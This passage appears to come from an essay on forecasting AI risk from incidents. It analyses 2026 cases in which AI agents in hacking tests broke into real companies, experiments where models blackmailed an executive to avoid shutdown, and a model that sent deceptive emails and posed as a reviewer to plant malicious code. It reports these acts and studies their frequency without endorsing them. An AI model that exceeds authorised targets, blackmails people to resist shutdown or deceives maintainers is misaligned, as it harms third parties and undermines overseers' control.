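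Part of the jump she describes may come from closer scrutiny, though. The investigators had around 1,300 transcripts of this incident, including the models' reasoning, and probably few earlier cases were examined as closely. There is also no scale for measuring half the distance to a takeover, and two data points are weak evidence of a trend. Her six months run until about the end of February 2027, and even then it will be hard to judge whether agents were capable of something they may not have tried.

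### Whether the lack of harm was reassuring

Cowen was less worried for two reasons. One, which he gave in Marginal Revolution, was that "inferior Chinese cyber-defense" seemed to have done fine. Hugging Face had first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines. Hugging Face used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days.

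Alexander replied that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had defended nothing, because it reviewed the records after the attackers had got what they wanted and didn't identify the culprit. Hugging Face's announcement supports this account of GLM-5.2, but the company also credits a separate AI-assisted system with noticing the intrusion. A forecaster could reasonably become a little more optimistic about how fast victims detect attacks and recover from them. The incident gives no reason for more optimism about keeping attackers out, because they moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend.

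Cowen's other reason was that, as far as anyone could tell, the incident had harmed nobody. The August account strengthens this argument in one respect. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one, so they could have done far more harm. They mostly didn't, apparently because they were only trying to pass a test. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. A forecaster who had feared that any AI system with such access would cause havoc should be slightly reassured.

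But a narrow aim limits harm only if pursuing it is harmless. Causing damage might help a model that was trying equally hard to win a contract or stop a rival's project.

Besides the hurricane, Alexander offered two comparisons that describe different mechanisms. In the first, a patient learns that she has early cancer and is reassured because she has only a mild cough. Cancer grows, so the first symptom is a poor guide to later ones. In the second, the first bomb at Pearl Harbor hits an empty part of a ship. The later bombs are no stronger, but there are many of them. By the rule for independent draws, given in the section on September 11, the worst of nine later events has a 90% chance of being worse than the first.

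He also thought forecasters don't need to estimate severity from this single case, since people already know how much damage hacking can do. This is a good reason to give the mild outcome little weight. But human hackers are an imperfect reference class, because most of them attack to steal, spy or extort, and these models had another purpose. Cowen's point is still weak evidence about what AI systems do with access once they have it, but forecasters can learn very little from it about the worst cases.

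### Whether the break-in is evidence about released models

Many people concluded from the break-in that current alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, doesn't work. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, called the argument invalid. He understood that OpenAI often experiments with new models that haven't had alignment training, and he suspected that this was true of some of the models involved. If so, their behavior can't show that the training fails.

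He didn't know whether alignment training would have prevented the attack, and he noted that released models often cheat too. He worried that people concerned about AI risk would overclaim and then look foolish when more evidence came out. Alexander found the reminder useful but pointed out that OpenAI had so far mentioned only the missing filters, so the rest was a guess.

Later evidence is consistent with the guess but doesn't confirm it. In its August account, OpenAI says an internal research model, never intended for the public, was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI also says it is now setting stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development, which suggests they were looser before. Greenblatt reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

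That 5% is not enough to show that the released model was much safer, because the model's share of all the test runs is unknown. If GPT-5.6 Sol made up 5% of the runs, it was as prone to join in as the research model. If it made up half of them, the research model was 19 times as prone. Either way, a released model took part, though without its normal safeguards.

OpenAI later found that some of those safeguards, the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This is OpenAI's own measurement, on the test that had gone wrong. Such a reduction would make break-ins by released models rare per task, but the number of break-ins also depends on how many tasks the models do and of what kind. Released models do an enormous number of tasks, though few are hacking problems with no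 solution.

The forecaster needs at least two estimates, because the break-in is direct evidence about research models tested without the usual safeguards but only indirect evidence about released models with their safeguards on. Suppose she had thought there was a 20% chance that released models would sometimes attack outsiders. She thinks a research model had a 30% chance of attacking outsiders by mid-2026 if that is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. The break-in should then raise her estimate for released models only to 27%.

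### How later reports changed the facts

Anyone who updated in July was working from accounts that the companies and investigators went on correcting for six weeks.

| Subject | First account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | Unknown, using a hosted or downloadable model (July 16) | OpenAI's own models, during a test (July 21) |
| The unreleased model | A "pre-release" model (July 21) | A research prototype never meant for release (July 28), similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol (August 26) |
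| Number of agents | Two (July 29) | About 700 (late August) |
| Other services | None mentioned (July 21) | Four accounts on four services (July 28) |
| First warning signs | July | May |
| Private data | Hugging Face still checking (July 16) | A limited amount taken (August 26) |

The largest correction was to the number of agents. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) described "two autonomous OpenAI agents" and named the two models, apparently counting each model as one agent. A month later, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported the investigators' count. Hugging Face also published more detail than OpenAI did. It released a 23-page report at the end of July, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its first statement (Fortune, 2026).

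The commentary contained small errors. Alexander first repeated a rumor that the unreleased model was GPT-6, then withdrew it after OpenAI's update. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, stated that nobody had stolen customer data, when Hugging Face had said only that it was still checking.

The correction on July 21 mattered most for forecasts. For the previous five days, the natural reading was that a criminal or spy had used an AI agent to attack Hugging Face. Like the espionage campaign, that would have been evidence about how people misuse AI. Hugging Face had considered two possibilities for the attacker's model, a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a downloadable one without any, but it was neither. A forecaster who had raised her estimate of criminal use on July 16 needed to reverse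 that update on July 21 and raise a different estimate. If she had written down her likelihood ratio, she could easily reverse the update by dividing her odds by it. She should also have kept some probability for explanations that nobody had yet suggested.

The later corrections had different implications for forecasts. Seven hundred cooperating agents are stronger evidence of the models' willingness to behave this way than two are, while a research prototype is weaker evidence about products than a model close to release. The warning signs in May hardly affect a forecast measured in years, but they matter for estimates of how often such incidents happen. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed some of the activity in late May, yet the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July didn't grasp its importance. If a company can miss signs like these for weeks, similar incidents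 elsewhere are more likely to have stayed hidden.

The forecaster can plan for such corrections before they arrive. Suppose that after OpenAI's first statement she thinks there is a 50% probability that such models are widely disposed to attack outsiders. She thinks an investigation would find many agents involved with probability 60% if they are and 20% if they aren't. Finding many agents would raise her probability to 75%, and finding few would lower it to 33%. She expects the first result with probability 40%, so the weighted average of the two updated probabilities is still 50%, as it must be.

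Corrections to first accounts can go in either direction. Most of the corrections here made the models' behavior look worse, but Anthropic's correction to its account of the espionage campaign lowered the request rate from thousands per second to several per second. Two cases can't show which direction is more common, so it's safer to make a smaller update on the first account and leave room to update again on the second.

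A new report about an old event also shouldn't be counted as a new event. The August findings could change a forecaster's view of how badly the models had behaved, but they didn't reveal another break-in at Hugging Face. Someone who treated each headline between July 16 and the end of August as a new event could easily have counted the same break-in five or six times.

### The question about stolen model weights

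The investigations didn't settle whether agents had copied out any model weights, which would potentially be much worse than what was already known. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on other computers. People wondered about this because, by July 19, agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. METR and Redwood Research couldn't answer because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the extent of the security compromise.

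In September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm by the end of the year that OpenAI's weights were stolen in the incident. Nobody had asked the question before July, so we can't tell from this figure how much the break-in changed forecasters' views.

Because the question requires a confirmed theft, 7% is a floor for the probability that a theft took place. If a real theft had a 50% chance of being confirmed by the deadline, the forecast implies a 14% chance that one happened. If that chance were only 25%, the forecast implies 28%. A No at the end of December would lower these estimates to about 8% and 23%, a proportionally smaller drop when confirmation is less likely.

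## Blackmail tests and searches of past test runs: measuring how often agents misbehave

An incident in July 2026 showed that AI models can break into outside companies on their own. Estimating how often this happens also requires knowing the number of runs in which it could have happened, which news reports usually leave out. Researchers can count both by building a situation that invites the behavior and running it many times, or by searching the records of past runs for cases that nobody noticed.

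### Blackmail in a built scenario

In 2025 Anthropic used the first method to study agentic misbehavior, meaning harmful or forbidden actions that an AI system takes on its own while carrying out a task. In the best-known experiment, a model managed email for a fictional company. It learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model could accept the shutdown or threaten to reveal the affair.

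Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. With 100 runs per model, the 95% interval around 96% is narrow, from about 90% to 99%.

That precision applies only to the scenario. Anthropic had designed it to leave the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and said it knew of no such behavior in real use. The frequency in ordinary use is a product of two factors:

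frequency = how often such a situation arises × how often the model then resorts to blackmail

The experiment measured only the second factor, how often an agent resorts to blackmail once the situation arises. If an agent is threatened by someone whose secrets it knows in one of every 10 million tasks, a 96% rate means about one case of blackmail per 10 million tasks. If that happens in one of every 10 billion tasks, blackmail is a thousand times rarer. The difference between 79% and 96% hardly matters compared with that uncertainty. The blackmail rate would probably also be lower in real offices, where an agent could usually object or ask somebody else.

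Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This suggests that the headline rate could understate how often the model would blackmail someone in a similar real situation.

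Later experiments on hacking found the opposite pattern. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Believing that a situation was fake was therefore associated with less blackmail in one experiment and more hacking in the other, so a forecaster can't correct both rates with the same adjustment.

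Anthropic warned that the hacking rates were probably higher than they would be in other settings, because the AI system running the simulation tried to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic also didn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions come up in real use.

A rate of zero is no easier to apply outside the test. Anthropic put eight released models through a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, and none carried it out, but a model deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic's pre-release tests had also shown no sign of break-ins as serious as those its models committed. None of those tests had combined a hacking exercise that looked partly real with a task that had no permitted solution.

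### Pressure on real people, and the questions about it

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character and motives. Shambaugh considered it the first case of its kind. The post made no demand, so it wasn't blackmail, but as in the experiment, an agent used what it had learned about a person against them when they stood in its way.

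A second case includes the number of attempts, which makes it possible to calculate a rate. From July 25 to 28, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran hacking tests on models it had deliberately given internet access. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It opened a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code, and it sent the maintainers deceptive emails. The programmer Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, quotes the institute's count of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, or 16%. That count covers two challenges, run with the developers' filters against hacking switched off.

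Forecasters had been betting on events of this general kind in Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?*, which stood at 89% in July 2025. The question resolves Yes if a major AI that nobody trained to cause harm causes or attempts significant harm, and this becomes public. One of its examples is a chatbot that blackmails its users with information they have submitted and is able to carry out the threat. Anthropic's experiment doesn't fit that example, because the executive was fictional.

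It is less clear whether the break-ins of 2026 count. The main rule, read literally, covers a model that attacks a real company. But the question's author explains that the question is about AI "spontaneously developing harmful goals", and excludes a model that escapes a test environment after being trained to do so. The models in the break-ins were doing a hacking task that people had given them. A forecaster who correctly predicted the break-ins might therefore still lose the bet.

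The Manifold question *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* covered 2025 and left Rob Toews, the Forbes contributor who had made the prediction, to decide afterward whether an incident counted. In April 2025 it stood at 48%. One trader wrote that with stricter criteria and a different judge, he would gladly bet it down to 20%. For him, more than half of that 48% reflected how generous Toews would be. A commenter pointed out that a Tesla driving itself into a truck could count as an AI safety incident, and that this had already happened.

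### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past test runs. By the next day it had found all three incidents it would report that month. By July 30 it had reached two victims, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

The rate of one incident per 47,000 runs is based on only three incidents. By the exact method used for the Tempe crash, the 95% interval is 0.62 to 8.77 expected incidents, or one per 228,000 runs to one per 16,000. Counting the six runs involved instead of the three incidents gives a rate of one in 23,500, with an interval of one in 64,000 to one in 10,800.

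The second interval is too narrow because the method assumes six independent events. The four runs that attacked the same company also shared a scenario and a model, Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular, the testing firm that built the scenario, had given its fictional target a name that nearly matched a real company's. If Irregular had invented a different name, probably none of the four attacks would have happened.

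Statisticians allow for such clusters by calculating an effective number of independent events. If the clusters contain k₁, k₂, … runs, that number is

(k₁ + k₂ + …)² / (k₁² + k₂² + …) = (4 + 1 + 1)² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2

The formula comes from the variance. If incidents arrive independently and each brings its own cluster of runs, the variance of the total number of runs is about 18, the sum of the squared cluster sizes. The standard deviation is then 4.2, or 71% of the six runs, which is the same relative uncertainty as for a count of two independent events. The six runs therefore give about as much information about the rate per run as two unrelated runs would.

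Actions within a run also depend on each other. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder about which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A model that has started a course of action tends to continue, so a run with 1,900 actions offers far fewer than 1,900 independent chances to stop.

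### Which runs belong in the exposure

The larger problem is the denominator of 141,006 runs, which includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. A run without access could not have ended in a break-in, so it shouldn't be counted. The table shows how the rate changes if only some of the runs had access.

| Runs with real access | Incidents per run | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
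| 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 110 |
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 160 to 1 in 11 |

The top of each interval is 14 times the bottom, while the largest denominator is 1,400 times the smallest. So a forecaster would learn more from knowing how many runs had access than from seeing a few more incidents.

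The British tests show how large the effect can be, since every attempt there had internet access. Their 16% rate is more than 3,600 times Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006 runs. The two rates measure somewhat different things, because the institute counted any unsanctioned action and none of the attacks succeeded. But at the institute's rate, about 40 of Anthropic's runs with internet access would have been enough to produce six bad ones.

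In three of the four incidents Anthropic has now described, the model was stuck, as well as having access, before it looked elsewhere. Opus 4.7 had attacked the intended target more than 1,800 times without finding the answer. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by accident, then tried to abandon the task but couldn't because of a faulty setup. In replays, the research model always gave up within a few turns of losing its target if it had a command for ending the task without penalty. So the relevant runs to count may be those with an open connection, an unsolvable task and no way to quit.

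The rate per run in Anthropic's review is therefore a product of at least two factors: how often a test goes wrong in this way and how often the model then attacks a real system. Better test design lowers the first factor. A forecaster needs the second factor for other settings where agents have internet access on purpose.

### One fault at four companies

More reports followed within weeks. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during an outside test. On September 18, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into the systems of three companies in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed a password in one run and used login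 details from public code repositories in the other two.

Irregular supplied all these tests, as well as Anthropic's. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's statement, traces the attacks to internet access that the firm had left open by mistake. Irregular told Sabin that the Gemini incident involved the same security issues as those at the other companies. So the four companies' reports aren't independent evidence that AI testing is badly run. Adding up the companies' victims could also count some of them twice. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each attacked a real site whose name matched a fictional target, and Opus 4.7 attacked a company where it found accounts apparently left by other AI systems.

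The later reports are better evidence about the models. Suppose that after Anthropic's disclosure, a forecaster gives even odds to two hypotheses: either only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models tend to attack real systems in a faulty test, or most leading models do. She thinks that Meta's model, given the same open connection, had a 20% chance of attacking under the first hypothesis and an 80% chance under the second. The Meta report raises the second hypothesis from 50% to 80%. If she assigns the same probabilities in Google's case, it rises to 94%. But she should use these likelihood ratios only if she would also have heard about companies whose models had the same connection and left real systems alone. Otherwise, she is updating on a selected sample.

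Searches that find nothing rarely get much attention. METR (2026) mentioned in a post on another subject that an initial scan of its own tests had turned up no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is evidence for a lower rate, but forecasters need to know how many runs were searched to use it. With no events in n runs, the rate has a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. A clean search of 10,000 runs with open internet access would put that limit at roughly 1 in 3,300, but if the runs were sealed, the search would provide almost no evidence about what models do once they get out.

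### How searching produces a cluster

A retrospective search is a search of old records for earlier instances of a behavior, prompted by the first known instance. It reveals events that happened long before anyone reported them. The table lists several cases from 2026, with the date each happened and the date it was reported.

| Case | Happened | Became public |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks an outside system | January | September |
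| Anthropic's first three reported incidents | April to July | July 30 |
| Gemini breaks into three companies | May | September 18 |
| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems, a code repository | May | September |
| OpenAI agents edit and probe Wikimedia sites | From May | October |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | July 16 |
| Models act against real people in British tests | July 25–28 | August 4 |

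Five of the seven cases had begun before the Hugging Face break-in, although sorting them by publication date makes it look as if a wave of incidents began in mid-July. The reports published in August and September were therefore not evidence that models had suddenly become more dangerous.

Even a constant rate of incidents can produce such a wave. Suppose one incident happens every month from January to September, and each has a 5% chance of coming to light unless somebody searches for it. From January to June the public hears of 0.3 incidents on average. In July companies begin searching, and they find and publish 80% of both the hidden incidents and the new ones. Over the next three months the public hears of about 4.6 old incidents and 2.4 new ones. Reports have risen 46-fold, from 0.05 a month to 2.3, while the rate of incidents hasn't changed. Once the companies have worked through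 the old cases, reports will fall to 0.8 a month, even if the models haven't improved.

Event dates are the better test for a trend, but here they are inconclusive. Of Anthropic's four incidents, one happened in January and three between April and July. If incidents were equally likely in each of those seven months, at least three of the four would fall in the last four months 43% of the time, so this pattern is no evidence of an increase. But Anthropic began hacking tests in February 2025. If the same opportunities had existed since then, the chance of all four incidents falling in the last seven of 18 months would be about 2%, which would strongly suggest growth. The conclusion depends on when models first had an open connection, so a forecaster must know how many opportunities there were each month before she can say that the rate is rising.

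A search can also miss cases, as Anthropic's first one missed the January incident. Including that incident raises the count from three to four, but the denominator must also include the other runs the search overlooked. A wider search then scanned for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

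Finding four out of four is only modest evidence that the search catches most incidents. A method that caught only half of all such incidents would still have had a 6% chance of finding these four. The test was probably also easy, since Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like. Finding "nothing as severe" doesn't rule out milder cases. In October The New York Times reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website.

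### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic viewed its incidents as mainly an operational failure. That view relied heavily on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude kept calling the real internet a simulation, and Anthropic mostly took those statements at face value. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the most recent of the three, had recognized a real company and stopped.

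By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the incidents on poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. In September, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned, based on experiments on the records of the same incidents. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

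In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions. In another experiment, researchers replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to uploading malicious software and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became much more likely to write that its target might be real, but it was about as likely as before to go ahead. It abandoned the upload only when it was told outright in a message that the system was live, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the replays.

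The experiments also weakened the comforting case, because they showed that the research model had stopped largely by luck. When researchers replayed its run from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions brought a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time. If a model that carries on once tends to keep carrying on, it might not have stopped at all. Anthropic didn't know which was closer to the truth. In July a forecaster could have mistaken one model's stopping for a sign that newer models stop.

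The two judgments lead to different forecasts of frequency from the same four incidents. Suppose a forecaster expects 0.2 further incidents in a year if the cause was purely operational, because Irregular has closed the connection, and 2 if the models themselves are inclined to attack. In July she gives the second explanation a 30% probability, so she expects 0.74 incidents. If the September findings raise that probability to 80%, her forecast more than doubles to 1.64, even without a new incident.

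Anthropic thought such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the classifiers that normally screen for hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both points support a low rate for released products, but they are little evidence of a low rate in tests that switch the safeguards off.

Google, by contrast, did not consider Gemini's behavior misaligned, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), because Gemini had mistaken the companies for authorized targets and stopped when it realized they were real. Anthropic held a similar position in July, before the experiments. Gemini's behavior may have been milder, since it stopped in all three cases, but a count of "misaligned break-ins" based on company statements would show four at Anthropic and none at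 Google.

### What press reports leave out

The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had known about the break-ins since late July and did not think they required public disclosure. Google confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked. When companies publish what they consider serious, the public record understates how often incidents happen and overstates how severe they typically are. Suppose companies disclose 20% of ten mild incidents and 90% of two severe ones. The public hears of about four incidents, nearly half of them severe, although only a sixth of all the incidents were severe.

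Incident databases share this bias and add their own errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that uses AI to write entries from news reports. It has two entries for the Meta break-in, both dated August 6. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) counts the changes to the victim's systems as harm to property, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. Someone counting entries would count the break-in twice, once as harmful and once as harmless.

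In May the monitor made three entries in two days, all with "first" in their titles, for what appears to be a single Google report about hackers using AI to build an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) attributes the attempt to a criminal group. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers* (2026) attributes it to groups backed by North Korea, China and Russia. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026) mentions only hackers.

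Incident counts can also be too low. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) combines three break-ins that took place between April and July into one entry dated September 1. A chart of entries by month would therefore show one incident in September instead of three between April and July.

Severity ratings are unreliable even when experts make them. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated the harm in ten incidents from another database. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few to measure agreement well, but a small change in average severity from one year to the next still gives a forecaster little evidence of a real change.

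The essayist Gwern, in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, argues more generally against learning from news reports. In a world of eight billion people, something bizarre is always happening somewhere, and news outlets report it. Ten stories of bad behavior are informative if they come from a village of 100 people, but almost uninformative if they come from the whole world. If AI agents carry out a billion tasks a day, a behavior that occurs once in ten billion tasks will still produce a true and alarming story every ten days on average.

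This is a strong reason not to infer a rate from the number of stories, but the comparison with people fails in one respect. A strange act by one person is little evidence about the other eight billion, whereas every copy of an AI model has the same training. If one copy attacks a real company when its task becomes impossible, other copies in the same position may well do the same. A single report can therefore justify a large update about what the model does in that situation, though it isn't evidence of how often the situation arises.

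## Forecasters who said in advance how much an event would move them

If a forecaster records in advance how much an event would change her estimate, hindsight has less influence on her update when the event happens. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to do this for dozens of AI events that might happen by 2030. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

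Eleven participants were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The other eleven were skeptics, made up of nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and two domain experts. The institute chose them because they disagreed, so neither group represents experts or forecasters in general.

The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

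### Measuring what a question is worth

For each event, participants gave the chance that it would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The institute then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen, using the rule that the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented forecaster, Alice, who gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her estimate to 28%. If that doesn't happen, her estimate must fall to

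(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 = 15.7%

The value of the question is the amount of uncertainty that Alice expects the answer to remove. The usual measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is its entropy, which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Alice's entropy is 0.500 today. It would be 0.593 at 28% and 0.435 at 15.7%, so on average she expects it to be

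0.35 × 0.593 + 0.65 × 0.435 = 0.490

The question therefore removes 0.010 of her 0.500 uncertainty, or about 2%. A Yes would make her less certain, because 28% is closer to one half, but the expected gain in certainty from a No is larger than the expected loss from a Yes.

Suppose a skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% gives some event a 1% chance and would move to 1% if it happened. Asking whether it will happen also removes about 2% of her uncertainty. The event would multiply her estimate by ten and Alice's by only 1.4, but the skeptic thinks it very unlikely. So the measure is good for choosing which questions to ask, but it doesn't show how far someone should move once an event has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues separately list "red flags", events that would greatly raise an estimate however unlikely they are.

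A question can also have no value to a forecaster because the answer would not change their estimate. The study's data, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, include a skeptic with the alias Eve, who put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. For one question to resolve yes, AI had to play a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks before 2030, and a security breach had to kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve gave this a 15% chance but said her estimate of catastrophe would still be 3% if it happened.

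### Which events would move each group

The table shows some of the events. Each figure is a separate median, so the estimates in a row don't have to average to the group's starting estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
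| Superforecasters' median for extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| A developer tries to shut down a power-seeking AI system | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
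| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

For each group, the most valuable question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such a change mainly as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. It is a poor warning sign because the question doesn't specify what that evidence would be.

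Otherwise the groups wanted different kinds of evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and would respond more to demonstrations of harm. Their estimate would rise to 1.3% if AI systems killed large numbers of people in two separate events, with more deaths in the second.

The question about evaluators was expected to close more of the gap between the groups than any other question, but still only about 5% of it. In the pair of participants with the median result, the skeptic's forecast was 0.2% and the concerned participant's was 22.9%. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic would hardly move, so the gap would widen from 22.7 to 30.3 percentage points. If evaluators didn't find them, the gap would narrow to 19.2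 points.

### Questions from conditional trees

In a related project, the institute asked experts to name the events themselves. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about extinction from AI, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving at some point before 2100. Each interviewee described a series of events, such as one by 2030 and another by 2050, and said how much each would change their estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such a series. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance, given the ones before it.

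The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions, which eight superforecasters rated for how informative they were. They rated the questions that resolve by 2030 as, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Eight raters are very few, and people on those platforms often pick questions because the events matter in themselves, rather than because the answers would be informative.

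One of the best questions, about shutting down a power-seeking AI system, removed an average of 1.6% of the raters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best platform question. Under the rules in Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting*, the developers must try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million, after it has done at least one of seven things on its own. These include taking a large amount of computing power, controlling a bank account or crypto wallet, manipulating people, interfering with weapons and hacking. The market's probability for this was 66%.

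An AI system that opens a crypto wallet meets the second condition just as one that seizes weapons does. A forecaster who says that a Yes would greatly worry her may be imagining the weapons. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people who already fear AI tend to picture an alarming Yes, while skeptics picture one that only technically satisfies the rules. Two people may therefore predict very different updates but react similarly to the actual event.

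### Results that people already expected

A 2025 pilot by METR and the institute asked about test results instead of incidents. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, counting growth in computing power and better algorithms. The median estimate was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.

When they then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, which almost closed the gap. But both groups thought they would learn little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected this by 2027.

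If a forecaster gives a result probability q, her estimate after seeing it can't be more than her present estimate divided by q. A result that she gives a 90% chance can therefore raise an estimate of 20% to at most about 22%. Anyone whose estimate would go from 8% to 18% must have given the month-long result less than a 45% chance.

The pilot was small, and its participants sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The superforecasters' median forecasts for four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, were all below 0.5%, while the experts' were all above 18%. The gap did not close even when both groups assumed that progress became three or ten times as fast.

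### Being worried in advance

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people, himself included, became worried about AI after trying a new model, even if they had expected models to improve. He argued that anyone who expects an event to make them more worried should already be partly worried.

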